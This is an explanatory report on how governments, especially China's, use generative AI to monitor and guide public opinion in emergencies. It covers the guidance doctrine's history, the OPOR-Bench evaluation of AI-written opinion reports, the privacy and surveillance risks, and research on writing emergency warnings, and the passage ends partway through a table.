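# Generative AI and the guidance of public opinion in emergencies: government uses, risks and ethics

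## What is public opinion guidance, and what do generative models add to it?

Public opinion guidance is the Chinese Communist Party's term for directing what the public hears and thinks about events. More loosely, it describes any government's effort to steer opinion. Emergencies intensify such efforts because officials have to find out quickly what people believe, tell them what to do, and answer for how the response is going. Generative models, which are AI systems that produce text, images, sound or video, are now used in all of this work.

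"Public opinion guidance" can translate two Chinese phrases. *Yulun daoxiang* means roughly the orientation of public opinion, and officials have used it mostly for keeping the press in line. *Yulun yindao* means leading opinion somewhere, and some translators prefer "channeling" for it. In *Censorship Practices of the People's Republic of China*, a study for a US congressional commission, Green, Sprott and colleagues (2024) translate *yindao* as "guidance" and describe a policy in which the Party actively cultivates support and selectively censors critics. Colville, Yang and colleagues argue in *Guided Intelligence* that guidance is different from censorship. It involves carefully choosing what people see as well as withholding information.

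Guidance depends on public opinion monitoring, the systematic collection and analysis of posts and news to tell officials what people are saying. In China, propaganda departments, internet regulators, news organisations, universities and private companies do this, usually around the clock, using web scraping, data mining and human analysts. The practice is common enough to have its own university textbooks. One of them, *网络舆情分析与管理* (*Online Public Opinion Analysis and Management*; Hao, 2026), covers collecting posts, scoring their sentiment, handling crises and guiding opinion.

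### The doctrine since 1989

The doctrine began as a lesson the Party drew from the Tiananmen protests. On 6 May 1989 Zhao Ziyang, then the Party's general secretary, told propaganda officials that there was "no big danger" in making the news a bit more open. After the army crushed the protests on 4 June, Zhao's opponents blamed this advice for newspaper coverage that had spread support for the students. Bandurski's *Guidance of Public Opinion* traces the term to those criticisms. According to the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, Zhao's successor Jiang Zemin introduced it officially that November. In 1996 Jiang still cited 1989 as proof that mistakes in leading opinion could be calamitous.

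Bandurski lists seven rules that have generally made up the doctrine, none of which concerns accuracy. Major Party media must carry nothing at odds with the Party. They should promote its policies and help the public understand them, bring differing opinion into line, stop unwelcome trends from spreading, reject news that is not in the Party's interest, follow propaganda discipline, and train journalists in propaganda technique.

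By the mid-2000s the internet had made it harder to suppress opinion outright. An article in a Chinese journalism magazine acknowledged this in February 2005. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China (CECC), a US government body, translated it as *Grasp the Techniques of Mastery and Guidance of Public Opinion* (2005). The article advised officials to let people speak, draw popular topics into forums that the Party supports, and help negative opinion "fade away" before it became a "public opinion crisis".

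Hu Jintao, who led the Party from 2002 to 2012, turned this advice into policy. In a speech at the *People's Daily* on 20 June 2008, about five weeks after the Sichuan earthquake, he called for "reporting authoritative information at the earliest moment possible" when sudden events occur. According to Qian Gang of the China Media Project, muzzling other voices had been enough under Jiang, but under Hu the Party also had to get its own voice heard and accepted.

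Whether this made the system more open is disputed. The Chinese media scholar Zhan Jiang read the move from *daoxiang* to *yindao* as a possible softening. Bandurski (2009) disagreed in *Su Rong's modern art of propaganda spin*, and the speech he translated there supports his view. Su Rong, Party secretary of Jiangxi province, told journalists that in sudden incidents and mass protests they must "get in faster", seize the initiative and work at "transforming resentment into trust". He placed all this under the older duty of correct guidance. Disaster coverage followed the same pattern. China Digital Times noted that Party leaders might encourage trusted outlets to report a mine accident quickly and from the scene, while keeping or tightening control over in-depth reporting.

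Two versions of Xi Jinping's speech of 19 August 2013 are in circulation. In the official English text, *Strengthen Public Communication* (Xi, 2025), he tells propaganda officials to "emphasize unity, stability and encouragement", favour positive messages and mind their timing, all of which is consistent with Hu's approach. But senior media figures who attended internal briefings told the South China Morning Post that Xi had wanted the Party to "wage a war to win over public opinion". Qian found no mention of a "public opinion struggle" in the first state reports, then traced the phrase's spread from an army notice to the *People's Daily* and at least 16 of 31 provincial propaganda chiefs. A supposed transcript appeared in November but remained unverified, according to The China Story's *Destiny's Mixed Metaphors*, so Xi's exact words are uncertain, though lower-level officials took up the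 combative version.

Since then the duty has widened beyond editors. Rules that the internet regulator issued in 2017 require chat group users and the companies that run the groups to "adhere to correct guidance". Xi has also pressed officials to rely less on deleting posts and more on engaging with people online. Green and colleagues found that many local leaders still delete posts first because they believe a quiet county helps their careers.

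### Risk and crisis communication

The other tradition draws on risk communication and the sociology of disasters. Risk communication developed in the 1970s and 1980s around disputes over nuclear power, chemicals and similar hazards, when researchers found that experts and the public judged the same danger very differently. Meanwhile, sociologists studied why people who hear a disaster warning often wait and look for confirmation before they act. The practice that grew out of both fields aims to give people timely, accurate and usable advice.

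In the United States, people who do this work are called public information officers. Several agencies usually share responsibility for public communication in a wildfire or flood, and each typically names its own officer, according to the CDC's *Essential Guide for Disaster Public Information Officers (PIOs)* (2026), a handbook from the US public health agency. ASPR TRACIE's *Information Management* (2026), US guidance for health emergencies, gives the purposes of communication during an incident as shaping awareness of the situation, enhancing trust and informing the actions of staff, patients and the public.

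A Chinese propaganda official would agree with much of this. Both traditions value speed, because a late official account gives rumours time to spread. Both want to prevent panic. Su, for example, complained that Chinese media had exaggerated the dangers of H1N1 flu. Both also need people to take specific actions, such as boiling water or leaving a valley. The American phrase about enhancing trust is awkward too, because a message that officials have the emergency under control can raise trust whether or not it is true.

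Rumour control can serve the public, as when officials correct a false report that a dam has burst. But Chinese authorities have often put orders to handle rumours in the same directives as orders to strengthen the channeling of public opinion, according to an essay on a Peking University site. The essay complains that rumour-busting can then become a tool for attacking popular opinion.

The clearest difference is in the treatment of criticism of officials. UNESCO's *Model Disaster Preparedness and Response Plan for Media Institutions* (2025) gives journalists a role that ranges from early warnings to investigations that hold the powerful to account. *Hu Jintao Speech Stresses Media's Role To Serve Party* (CECC, 2008) reports that after the 2008 earthquake, Chinese officials ordered the media to play up the rescue and tried to stop them from covering the badly built schools in which thousands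 of children are thought to have died. News of the rescue may well have been true and useful, but parents in other earthquake zones most needed to know about the schools. Bandurski (2009), in *Why should state enterprises channel public opinion*, makes the general charge that leaders treat real crises as public relations problems, and care less about solving them than about convincing people that they do not exist.

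Chinese censors do allow some criticism, within limits that the Party sets. They leave room for complaints about local corruption and mismanagement, which give people an outlet for anger and let the central leadership blame its subordinates. The Party can also move these limits. Early in the COVID-19 outbreak, censors suppressed mentions of the whistleblower Li Wenliang, but after a public outcry official outlets praised him.

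Su also answered Western critics by pointing to the restrictions that the US military placed on journalists travelling with its troops in Iraq, and concluded that Western freedom of speech was a fiction. The example doesn't support that conclusion. It does support the narrower point that a government's professed tradition is poor evidence of how it behaves under pressure, and that American or European practice deserves the same scrutiny as Chinese practice.

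### What counts as an emergency

Chinese law defines emergencies broadly. Article 2 of the National People's Congress' *Emergency Response Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2024)* (2024), in force since 1 November 2024, covers events that occur abruptly, cause or may cause serious social harm, and call for emergency measures. The article names four kinds of emergency, and a national emergency plan that the Zhengzhou Daily (2025) printed in February 2025 gives examples of each.

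| Kind of event | Examples in the 2025 plan |
|---|---|
| Natural disasters | Floods, droughts, severe weather, earthquakes, landslides, forest and grassland fires |
| Accidents | Industrial and transport accidents, oil spills at sea, nuclear accidents, pollution, breaches of network and data security |
| Public health events | Epidemics, group illness of unknown cause, mass poisoning, unsafe food or medicines, animal disease |
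| Public security incidents | Crime, terrorism, "mass incidents", ethnic and religious incidents, financial and foreign-related incidents |

"Mass incidents", the official term for large protests and unrest, is the entry that matters most for guidance. The law puts earthquakes and demonstrations under one heading, and an event qualifies even if the harm is only possible. An official who has learned to publish an authoritative account of a flood before others do can do the same for a protest over unpaid wages. Article 3 does, however, sort the other three kinds of incident into four grades of severity, but not public security incidents.

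The broad definition is worded the same in the 2021 draft, the 2023 draft and the final text, which Wei (2024) sets side by side in *Emergency Response Law (Revision)*. A separate bill on natural disasters, in NPC Observer's copy of *中华人民共和国自然灾害防治法（草案征求意见稿）* (2026), is narrower. It requires a natural cause and harm to life, property, the functioning of society or the environment. A sensible core definition for comparing countries is a sudden event that threatens serious harm and calls for urgent measures, such as a natural disaster, an accident, an epidemic or violent unrest. This excludes peaceful protest and falling share prices.

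### Informing, persuading, suppressing

Governments speak in emergencies with three different aims, which official language tends to blur. Imagine a city with a river about to flood.

The first official message gives the expected height of the water, the streets at risk and the road that is still open. It is meant to inform, and it succeeds if people end up with true beliefs they can use. Another message is for residents who know these facts but are staying put. It urges them to leave, perhaps by describing a neighbour who stayed too long last time. This is persuasion, and it succeeds only if people change what they think or do. Persuasion can work by giving people reasons, but it becomes manipulation when it works by deceiving them or bypassing their judgement.

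Meanwhile, somebody posts that the city's pumps have been out of order since spring. Officials might answer the post, which would be informing or persuading. They might have it deleted. Or they might leave it up and release so many cheerful posts about rescue crews that hardly anyone sees it. Unlike the flood warning, deleting and drowning out are meant to make people hear less of what others have to say. Officials can do this without making any false statements, so checking their posts for accuracy will not reveal it.

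Chinese guidance is designed to build support for the Party and suppress discontent at the same time. Green and colleagues describe a strategy of doing both by saturating the information space with light, bland content. Deleting critical posts requires access to the platform, while drowning them out in this way requires a great deal of text, which until recently people had to write.

### How a language model produces text

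A large language model is a generative model that produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again. Generating a 200-word warning takes a few hundred rounds.

The scores come from training. Developers run the model over a vast body of text and adjust its internal numbers, often billions of them, so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that came next. They then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers, which makes it usable as a chatbot. This later stage also gives a developer, or a regulator acting through the developer, a chance to build in preferred answers. Colville and colleagues found official Chinese positions in models from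 all ten companies they tested.

The choice of token usually involves some chance. A setting called temperature controls how much. The software divides each score by the temperature before it computes the probabilities. Suppose that after "By morning the river will" a model at temperature 1 gives "rise" 60 per cent, "crest" 30 and "fall" 10, ignoring all other words. Raising the temperature to 2 brings the probabilities closer together, to about 47, 33 and 19 per cent, while lowering it to 0.5 moves them further apart, to about 78, 20 and 2. This randomness is one reason the same question can get different answers, and why Colville and colleagues asked a question three times when they doubted the first reply.

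Lowering the temperature makes the model choose its most likely next word more often, whether or not that word is correct. If that word is "rise" and the river is going to fall, the model will be wrong more often. The calculation does not check the sentence against what the river is doing. The model has learned which words tend to follow which, and this captures a great deal of real knowledge because most text about rivers makes sense. Where it lacks that knowledge, it still produces a next word. It can give a plausible but wrong shelter address or road number as fluently as a correct one, so readers cannot tell from the style that it is wrong.

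A model's training data is a poor source in an emergency, because the facts that matter are hours old and training ended months before. Many chatbots now search the web or read an official feed, which puts the current warning into the model's input before it answers. This helps a lot, but the answer then depends on what the search finds, and the model can still misstate a correct source.

### What is new

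Chinese officials had plenty of software for managing public opinion before generative models. A 2014 survey by a military college, which Green and colleagues cite, counted 104 certified opinion-management systems from 93 companies, most of them much alike. They gathered posts, sorted them by topic, picked out controversies, traced how a story had spread and compiled briefings. Some of the underlying tools could already produce automatic summaries, so generative models are less of a break with the past than they seem. But these systems worked on what other people had written, and a person still had to draft any reply officials wanted to make.

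Such people are scarce. A county propaganda department has between 10 and 50 employees, and the average county has about 500,000 inhabitants, so there is one employee for every 10,000 to 50,000 people. In poorer counties, the staff who watch the internet often have another main job. A tool that saves drafting time therefore probably matters most in the offices with the least capacity to check its drafts.

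Generative models can also translate warnings for people whom a single-language warning would miss, though quality varies by language. Singapore's digital minister has cautioned that Western models, which are trained mainly on English text, may not meet Southeast Asia's needs.

Generative models' ability to hold a conversation is a larger change. A broadcast gives everyone the same message, while a chatbot can advise someone on whether to evacuate their street with a parent who uses a wheelchair. It can also keep trying to persuade someone who is reluctant to leave or angry with the mayor.

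Generative models can also imitate many kinds of people. A model can turn one message into a thousand different posts, in the voices of a nurse, a retired miner and an irritated student, so drowning out a complaint no longer requires a large team of writers. The variation also makes copied opinion harder to spot, because the older systems relied partly on measuring how similar texts were.

Anyone can make these savings, not only governments. In *"Reshaping" and "High Risk"*, Huang and Yao (2024), two scholars at Huaqiao University in China, expect generative AI to make opinion easier for everyone to produce, give private capital more power and make false information harder to detect. They reason from existing research and report no experiment. They recommend supervision by many parties and a stronger capacity for guiding opinion, so a technology that officials can use to guide the public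 also becomes a reason to guide it more.

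## How do models turn online posts into reports for officials?

A serious flood can produce tens of thousands of posts in a day, far more than a county office can read. Officials want a few pages that explain what happened, what people think of it, whether interest is still growing and how to respond. A language model can now draft the whole report.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OPOR-Bench*, built what they describe as the first benchmark, or standard test, for this task. They write the task as a short formula:

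*R* = LLM(*P*, *X*, *Y*)

*X* is a set of news articles about an event, *Y* is a set of social media posts about it, *P* is the prompt (the written instructions to the model), and *R* is the report. The formula doesn't show how much work goes into choosing the articles and posts and deciding what the model should be instructed to look for.

### Collecting and filtering

Collection usually starts with a search for keywords, place names and dates. Yu and colleagues gathered data on 463 crises from 2012 to 2025, 95 from older datasets and 368 from Wikipedia's lists of disasters and EM-DAT, an international disaster database. For each event, they collected the news articles cited on its Wikipedia page, and posts on X from a week before the event to a month after it. They ended up with 8,842 articles and 185,554 posts, or about 19 articles and 400 posts per event. Natural disasters make up 45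 per cent of the events. The rest are human-caused, and include transport and industrial accidents, disease outbreaks, violence and political crises.

An official would rarely have such tidy material. Wikipedia's editors had already chosen the articles, often with hindsight, whereas reports on the first evening of a real flood contradict each other. A live emergency also produces far more than four hundred posts, so they must be filtered before a model can summarise them, which is harder than it looks.

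In an invented example, 500 of 100,000 posts that mention a flood report real danger, such as a family stuck on a roof. A filter catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 99,500. Staff receive 450 correctly flagged posts and 4,975 wrongly flagged ones, so only about 8 per cent of the flagged posts report real danger.

The filter still helps by cutting the number of posts to read to 5,425 and raising the share of real reports from one in 200 to about one in 12. But a person would need 15 hours to read those posts at ten seconds each, and the filter has missed 50 reports of real danger.

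The share is so low because there are 199 harmless posts for each real report, so even a small error rate on the harmless posts produces many false flags. Catching all 500 real reports would alone raise the share to only 9 per cent, whereas cutting the error rate on harmless posts from 5 per cent to 1 per cent would raise it to 31 per cent. But a stricter filter usually misses more real reports.

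Another option is to run the flagged posts through a second filter. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, it would leave 405 real reports and about 249 false ones, so 62 per cent would be real. It would also discard another 45 real reports. But the errors of two language models trained on similar text probably wouldn't be independent, since both will often misclassify the same sarcastic posts.

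Engineers at Texas A&M University are developing a filter called CrisisSense-LLM. According to Texas A&M's *Researchers develop AI tool to improve crisis communication* (2026), it labels each post by the type of event, whether the post is informative, and what humanitarian information it contains, so that staff can go straight to reports of damage or requests for rescue. The team worked with posts from past disasters that people had already labelled, and has not yet used the system during a live disaster.

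### Sorting by author, topic and mood

The remaining posts need sorting by who wrote them, their topic and their mood. Older software often needed a separate classifier trained for each of these tasks, but an analyst using a language model can describe the categories in ordinary words in the prompt.

Yu and colleagues divide authors into "netizens" and "authoritative institutions", which include government agencies, news media and NGOs. They had a small model, GPT-4o mini, label each post's author from the text alone, and told it that netizens usually write informally and institutions formally. On posts whose authors were already known, it scored 0.78 on a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. Relying on style is risky in an emergency, because the model could mistake a village official who types "get out now!!" for a netizen, or a hoaxer who copies the wording of a ministry notice for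 an institution.

For each group, the model then has to give the main topics, the general mood and two or three key viewpoints, with quotations where possible. This is useful for learning what most people are angry about, but less so for finding the one resident who has smelled gas. Sorting by mood can also hide facts. A report could easily count an angry post such as "I've called the fire brigade three times and nobody has come" as negative sentiment when it is a request for rescue.

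Yu and colleagues found that the model described public opinion less well when it was given more posts. The correlation between the number of posts and the score for this part of the report was −0.44, and the problem became pronounced at around 700 posts. An analyst who puts every post into the prompt may therefore get a poorer account of public opinion than one who takes a good sample.

### Dating the phases

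Chinese researchers who study public opinion commonly treat a controversy as having a life cycle, which Yu and colleagues divide into three phases. During incubation, the people talking about the event are mostly those directly affected. At the peak, attention grows very fast and new controversies branch off. During the decline, most people move on, although unresolved grievances can flare up again. These phases suggest when officials should act. Yu and colleagues describe incubation as a period for early warning and the peak as a critical window for shaping public opinion.

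Each event in the benchmark has four reference dates: the start of each phase and the end of the last one. Six graduate students, working in pairs, set these dates using a tool that charted the volume of posts. The models rarely identified them correctly. Their average score was 1.25 out of 5, where 1 means that none of the four dates was right and 2 means that one was, so at least three-quarters of the reports got every date wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model overall, averaged only 1.28.

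This is probably because no post states these dates. They are turning points in the number of posts, so a model reading text has to infer them. A simple program that counts posts per day would work better. All five models in the test date from 2024 or 2025, and a newer model that can write and run such a program would probably do much better. It would still face a problem the students didn't have, because nobody in the middle of an emergency knows whether the peak has passed.

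### Summarising and recommending

A finished report has a title, a summary, a timeline, an account of opinion (which the benchmark calls the "focus") and suggestions for what to do. Yu and colleagues had each model write its reports both all at once and one part at a time. The first method gave slightly better titles and summaries, while the second mostly gave better timelines and accounts of opinion.

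Another language model graded the thousands of reports. It checked facts against a reference drawn from Wikipedia, compared each report's account of public opinion with the posts, and judged the suggestions from its general knowledge. It gave each report 15 scores, each from 1 to 5. The table shows the average scores when GPT-4o was the grader.

| Model | Title | Summary | Timeline | Focus | Suggestions | Overall |
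|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.4 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.67 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.3 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.63 |
| GPT-4o | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.61 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.2 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 3.52 |

The best and worst models are only 0.19 points apart, while replacing GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V3 as the grader raised the average score by 0.40. The ranking doesn't mean very much, because the choice of grader made about twice as much difference as the choice of model.

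In their summaries, the models usually identified the type of event (about 4.3) and did fairly well on time and place (3.9), but they scored only 2.6 for naming the people and organisations involved and what they did. By the benchmark's definitions, even a summary that scores 3 has missed important actors. This is a serious gap in a report on, say, a factory explosion, where the owner and the safety inspector are a large part of the story. The models also did better on industrial and transport accidents than on floods and wildfires. Yu and colleagues suspect that accidents leave clearer records, such as official investigations, while information about a wildfire is scattered across many places and days.

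A report's suggestions move from describing public opinion to managing it. When the models wrote part by part, the prompt specified at most 200 words of practical advice to "manage the situation, improve public perception, or enhance engagement". The grader scored this advice on relevance, feasibility and innovation, and on "emotional guidance" and trust-building. Full marks for emotional guidance require a layered plan to support people emotionally and repair their trust, with measures to keep it going.

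Some of this is reasonable, since frightened people need support and officials should win back trust they have lost. But none of the four criteria covers whether the advice is honest or whether the public's complaint is correct. If residents are angry that the city's pumps failed, a plan to soothe them might do better on emotional guidance than a plan to repair the pumps, though the repair plan should do well on feasibility.

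The scores for suggestions are also the least reliable in the benchmark. To compare human and automatic scores, Yu and colleagues had the three experts who designed the criteria grade 500 reports. The experts' agreement with each other, where 1 is perfect, was between 0.62 and 0.68 on the four criteria for suggestions and at least 0.79 on everything else. GPT-4o matched the experts poorly on suggestions. Its rank correlation with them was 0.22 for feasibility and about 0.5 for the other three criteria, compared with 0.72 to 0.85 for the rest of the report. A correlation of 1 means both ranked the reports in the same order, and one around 0 means the orders were unrelated. DeepSeek-V3 was close to useless as a judge of suggestions, with correlations of 0.11 or less.

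Apart from the titles, the models got their highest marks for their recommendations, which the grader was worst at grading. An official who receives a confident list of recommendations from such a system therefore has little evidence that they are sound.

### Where governments use these systems

The best-documented use is in China. CAICT's *Research Report on Governance Modernization in the Digital Age* (2023), from a think tank under the industry ministry, counted at least 56 Chinese vendors that had supplied large models for government work. Most of them focused on public services and city management, but a service that answers questions can also monitor opinion. In Guangdong, China Telecom's model helps run a government hotline called "Heart of Guangdong" and searches the call records for "hot-button events" to report to decision-makers. Such hotlines hold a great deal of material; Beijing's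 received 75.9 million calls in 2022.

Adoption sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Within two months, governments in cities including Beijing and Shenzhen had adopted generative AI, according to Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments*. Liaoning province connected DeepSeek to its hotline to send complaints to the right department faster, and police in Chengdu connected it to their data centres. Changsha built a version for fires and public safety incidents. It analyses city data in real time and supports command decisions, according to Global Times' *Chinese localities adopt DeepSeek as application of AI accelerates in China*. Global Times is a state newspaper and had strong reason to present the system favourably. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek* is more sceptical, and describes some of the local experiments as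 apparent bids for attention that may be more symbolic than substantive.

By October 2025 monitoring of this kind was national policy. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), co-issued with the main planning agency, list 13 uses for models in government. For emergencies, they encourage departments to use models to analyse an incident's severity, spread and trends together with "public reactions", to warn of risks and to recommend a response. Models should play only a "supportive" role, and county governments should normally use a higher-level government's model instead of building their own. The guidelines also require strict review of model output in services for the public and businesses, such as chatbots. That requirement doesn't cover internal reports on public opinion, so they may reach decision-makers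 with less checking.

The most worrying evidence concerns minority languages. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, found that the Chinese government is developing, and in some cases testing, models that analyse public sentiment in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. Commercial models handle these languages badly because the market for them is small. China has about 6 million Tibetans, for instance, in a population of 1.4 billion. The government is therefore paying to develop the models itself.

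One recipient is a laboratory that the education ministry set up at Minzu University of China in 2023. Its researchers collect text, pictures, emoticons and videos, and aim to build a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that combines monitoring, early warning and decision-making. The laboratory justifies this by saying that people with "ulterior motives" spread false information to undermine ethnic unity, which can escalate into "major, malicious incidents". It also plans to cover countries along the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme, some of which have speakers of the same languages.

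Ryan and colleagues rely heavily on websites, project titles and procurement notices, and they acknowledge that the evidence is partial. Such documents are much better evidence of what the state wants to build than of how well it works. Lopez and Ottinger (2026), in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, argue that AI policing of minority languages is weaker than many people assume. The models they tested still wrote hate speech in Kazakh and Mongolian when asked. This evidence is indirect, because refusing a request and finding a forbidden post are different tasks, but it fits with ASPI's finding that commercial models are poor at these languages. It is weaker evidence of what a state laboratory can do with its own data.

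Most of the known tools elsewhere have narrower aims. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization ran a "social listening" platform called EARS, which sorted public posts about the disease by topic so that health officials could see which questions and rumours were becoming more common. An agency that sees a vaccine rumour spreading can answer it before the next clinic opens. EARS only classified and counted posts, and people decided what to advise. The Texas team hopes to go further and build an agent that emergency managers can question during a disaster.

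### Missing people and fake ones

Posts are a poor sample of the public because they leave out people who don't use the platform or who talk only in private groups. In a disaster, the worst-hit district may also have no electricity or phone signal. It then looks calm because few people there can post, while residents of a district with only minor flooding and working internet post thousands of complaints. Officials who send help where the most posts come from will sometimes send it to the wrong place.

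OPOR-Bench has similar gaps. It covers 108 countries, but only 15 of its 463 events are from South America. All the posts come from X, which China blocks, although Chinese officials are among the likely users of such reports. The good results for describing opinion may not carry over to Weibo, where people write under censorship and often use puns and hints to get round it.

Language creates gaps too. A system that handles Tibetan badly will miss a Tibetan speaker's report of a landslide as well as their complaint about the Party. Better models would therefore help both rescuers and censors. It is hard to say whether Tibetan speakers should want the technology to improve, because that depends on who would use it.

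Censorship distorts the data further. Ryan and colleagues found that AI now does much of China's online censorship and can delete banned posts within seconds. If the monitoring system only collects the posts that remain, its reports to officials will underrepresent the opinions the government censors.

Bots (automated accounts) can make a fringe opinion look popular. OPOR-Bench has two author categories and neither is for bots, so a bot that writes casually counts as a netizen. Suppose that 300 of 400 posts come from real people, 200 of whom are angry with the mayor, and the other 100 come from bots that one operator runs to praise the mayor. The true share of angry people is 67 per cent, but the report will put it at 50. If the operator works for the mayor's own propaganda office, the government's bots have distorted the government's report. Comparing posts with hotline calls, sensor readings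 and reports from staff at the scene would catch some of these errors, because it is harder to fake all of these sources.

### Rescue and early suppression

The same software can find people who need rescuing from a flood and people who are planning a march. Both jobs involve collecting posts, picking out the rare ones that matter, working out where they came from and sending an alert. If a hotline suddenly gets 200 calls about brown tap water, a model can group the calls so that officials can send an engineer to the treatment works within the hour. Officials can also use the model to find callers who mentioned a protest and send police to their homes.

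Chinese law counts both fires and unrest as emergencies, so a model that warns officials of "potential risks", as the 2025 guidelines suggest, could be warning of either. The Ethnic Unity Law, which took effect in 2026, goes further by telling local governments to strengthen early warning of "major risks and hazards in the ethnicity sector", as Lopez and Ottinger point out. In its preface to the English translation of the CAICT report, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology infers from local governments' focus on detecting and suppressing disturbances early that they are using these models to intensify surveillance. The inference is plausible, but the four projects that CAICT describes in detail mostly involve answering questions and routing complaints.

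False flags also do far more harm in police work. In the flood example, a wrong flag wastes ten seconds. If police ran a filter with the same error rates over 100,000 posts to find 500 people planning violence, it would flag 450 of them, along with 4,975 people who had planned nothing. If officers questioned everyone flagged, more than nine in ten interviews would be with innocent people. Peaceful protesters are even worse off, because even a correct flag harms them.

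Working out a government's purpose requires looking beyond the software to the categories it searches for, whether alerts go to the fire service or the police, and what happens to the data after the flood recedes.

### Privacy and self-censorship

Somebody asking for rescue may post their name, address and medical condition, and be glad for any official to read the post. This doesn't mean they have agreed to let the government keep it, link it to their other posts or use it in a later investigation. Models make such linking easier, because an analyst can ask for a summary of somebody's opinions and friends instead of reading through years of their posts.

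China's Personal Information Protection Law requires state agencies to stay within their legal authority and to handle no more personal information than they need for their duties. In an emergency, though, officials can argue that they need a great deal. CAICT noted at the end of 2023 that China had no detailed requirements on transparency or bias for the government's own use of AI. The country's main rules on generative AI cover services to the public, so they don't apply to a model that only officials use.

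Several other governments had by then told their staff not to put citizens' private information into chatbots. This rule makes sense for a clerk using a public chatbot, but it does little to restrain an agency that runs a model on its own servers. Rules for monitoring in emergencies would also need to cover collection and storage. For example, they could require agencies to delete rescue requests after a fixed period and withhold them from the police unless a court agrees.

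People who think the police are reading their posts may also stop posting. The doctor Li Wenliang warned colleagues about a new illness in a private chat group at the end of 2019, and police reprimanded him for it. Doctors who heard about this had a reason not to share warnings of their own. How common such silence is is hard to measure, because unwritten posts leave no trace and people may stay quiet for many other reasons.

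Even so, the effect is bad for the monitors as well as the public. People are most likely to hold back early, unconfirmed and embarrassing reports, which are the most useful ones for early warning. If a government punishes people for the posts it finds, it will gradually find fewer of them, and its reports may show a calm population until the trouble is too large to hide.

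## How well do models write emergency warnings?

When a river is about to flood, officials have to warn people within minutes, usually in a few lines on a phone. Researchers worked out what such a message needs long before language models existed, so the models' warnings can be judged against that standard. So far, models seem to write clear and mostly sound warnings when they are given the facts. They do worse in some languages and when giving advice for a kind of hazard they have not been trained on. Missing or invented facts can also be hard to notice in a fluent draft.

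### What a warning has to contain

The usual standard comes from the disaster researchers Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen, who in 1990 identified five kinds of content that motivate people to protect themselves:

- the source, meaning who is sending the message
- the hazard and what it can do to people
- the place and the people at risk
- the time by which to start acting, and to have finished
- the protective action, such as leaving or staying indoors

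*Key elements of effective warnings*, from PreventionWeb, the United Nations' site on disaster risk, lists the same five elements. *The Warning Lexicon* (Sutton, Olson and Waugh, 2023) reviews research in which acronyms and technical terms reduced understanding and delayed action, while a familiar source at the start of a message made people more likely to understand and believe it. Order also matters, and the convention for a long phone alert is source, hazard, place, action, time.

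Most of this research measures what people think of a message, not what they do. Participants read a warning about an imaginary event and rate whether they understand it, believe it, feel it applies to them and could decide what to do. Researchers avoid asking whether people would leave, because people overestimate their willingness to act when nothing is at stake. There is therefore good evidence that the five elements help people understand a message, but less direct evidence that they save lives.

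Human writers often leave some of them out. Sutton's (2025) written testimony to a US House committee, *Effective Alerts and Warnings*, reported that only 8.5 per cent of the phone alerts sent in the United States from 2012 to 2022 contained all five. She partly blamed weak requirements. Before an organisation can send alerts, only one person has to take a two-hour online course and only one has to send a test message, even if many colleagues will have access. The monthly proficiency check tests the software, and an official can pass it by sending the word "Test" three times.

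Wireless Emergency Alerts, the US system that reaches phones in a chosen area without anyone signing up, originally limited messages to 90 characters. The limit rose to 360 in 2019, but Sutton says many officials still send only the 90-character version.

### The Warning Lexicon

Sutton, Olson and Waugh built the Warning Lexicon so that officials would not have to find the right words during a disaster. They began with 470 message templates from eight US metropolitan areas and broke them down into hazards, impacts and actions. They found 372 protective actions, many of them the same advice in different words, and reduced these to 112. Fifteen specialists then checked the statements for accuracy, and five communication experts checked the language. The team dropped "stay away from sick people" after one of the experts objected that it could stigmatise some groups and that nobody can reliably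 tell who is sick in public.

The Lexicon covers 48 hazards, from avalanches to failures of the emergency phone line. Each entry gives the writer statements about the hazard's effects and a list of suitable actions to choose from, with gaps to fill in for the source, place and time. The team had not tested the example templates on the public when it published the Lexicon, and it warned that some might exceed 360 characters. In a later experiment, reported in *The Complete Message is the Best Message* (Sutton, Olson and colleagues, 2025), people understood and believed a Lexicon message more than one written in the usual way, and felt more able to act on it, even when the usual message contained all five elements.

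Officials can draft warnings from templates without a language model. *IPAWS Message Design Dashboard Now Available* describes software from FEMA, the US disaster agency, that takes the details of an emergency from an official and produces a 90-character and a 360-character draft, based on vetted content for more than 50 hazards. A language model should therefore be compared with a good template as well as with a tired official writing from scratch. Its likely advantages are in cases that templates handle badly, such as a flood that has also damaged a chemical plant, or a long, messy incident log that must be reduced to three facts.

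### Rewriting a bad alert

*Alert! Crafting evidence-based warning messages with Generative AI*, a PreventionWeb article by Snair, Miller and Erwin, gives an example of how warnings go wrong. The alert comes from a simulated emergency in which a derailed train leaks ammonia in the fictional Riverside County, Missouri. It is 372 characters long, 12 over the limit, and much of the text doesn't help residents.

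| Wording in the alert | Problem | In the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| "RCEMA" | Many residents won't know the acronym | The agency's name |
| "LVL 3 HAZMAT INCIDENT" | A classification for emergency crews | Left out |
| "MP 28.3 BNSF corridor" | A milepost on a railway line | "A derailed train" |
| "Anhydrous Ammonia (NH3)" | Identifies the chemical twice but not its effects | "Ammonia" and the risk of death |
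| "ERZ", "sectors 7A & 7B" | Residents don't have the planners' map | The two boundary roads only |
| "initiate SIP protocols" | Means "shelter in place", but doesn't explain how | Three simple steps |
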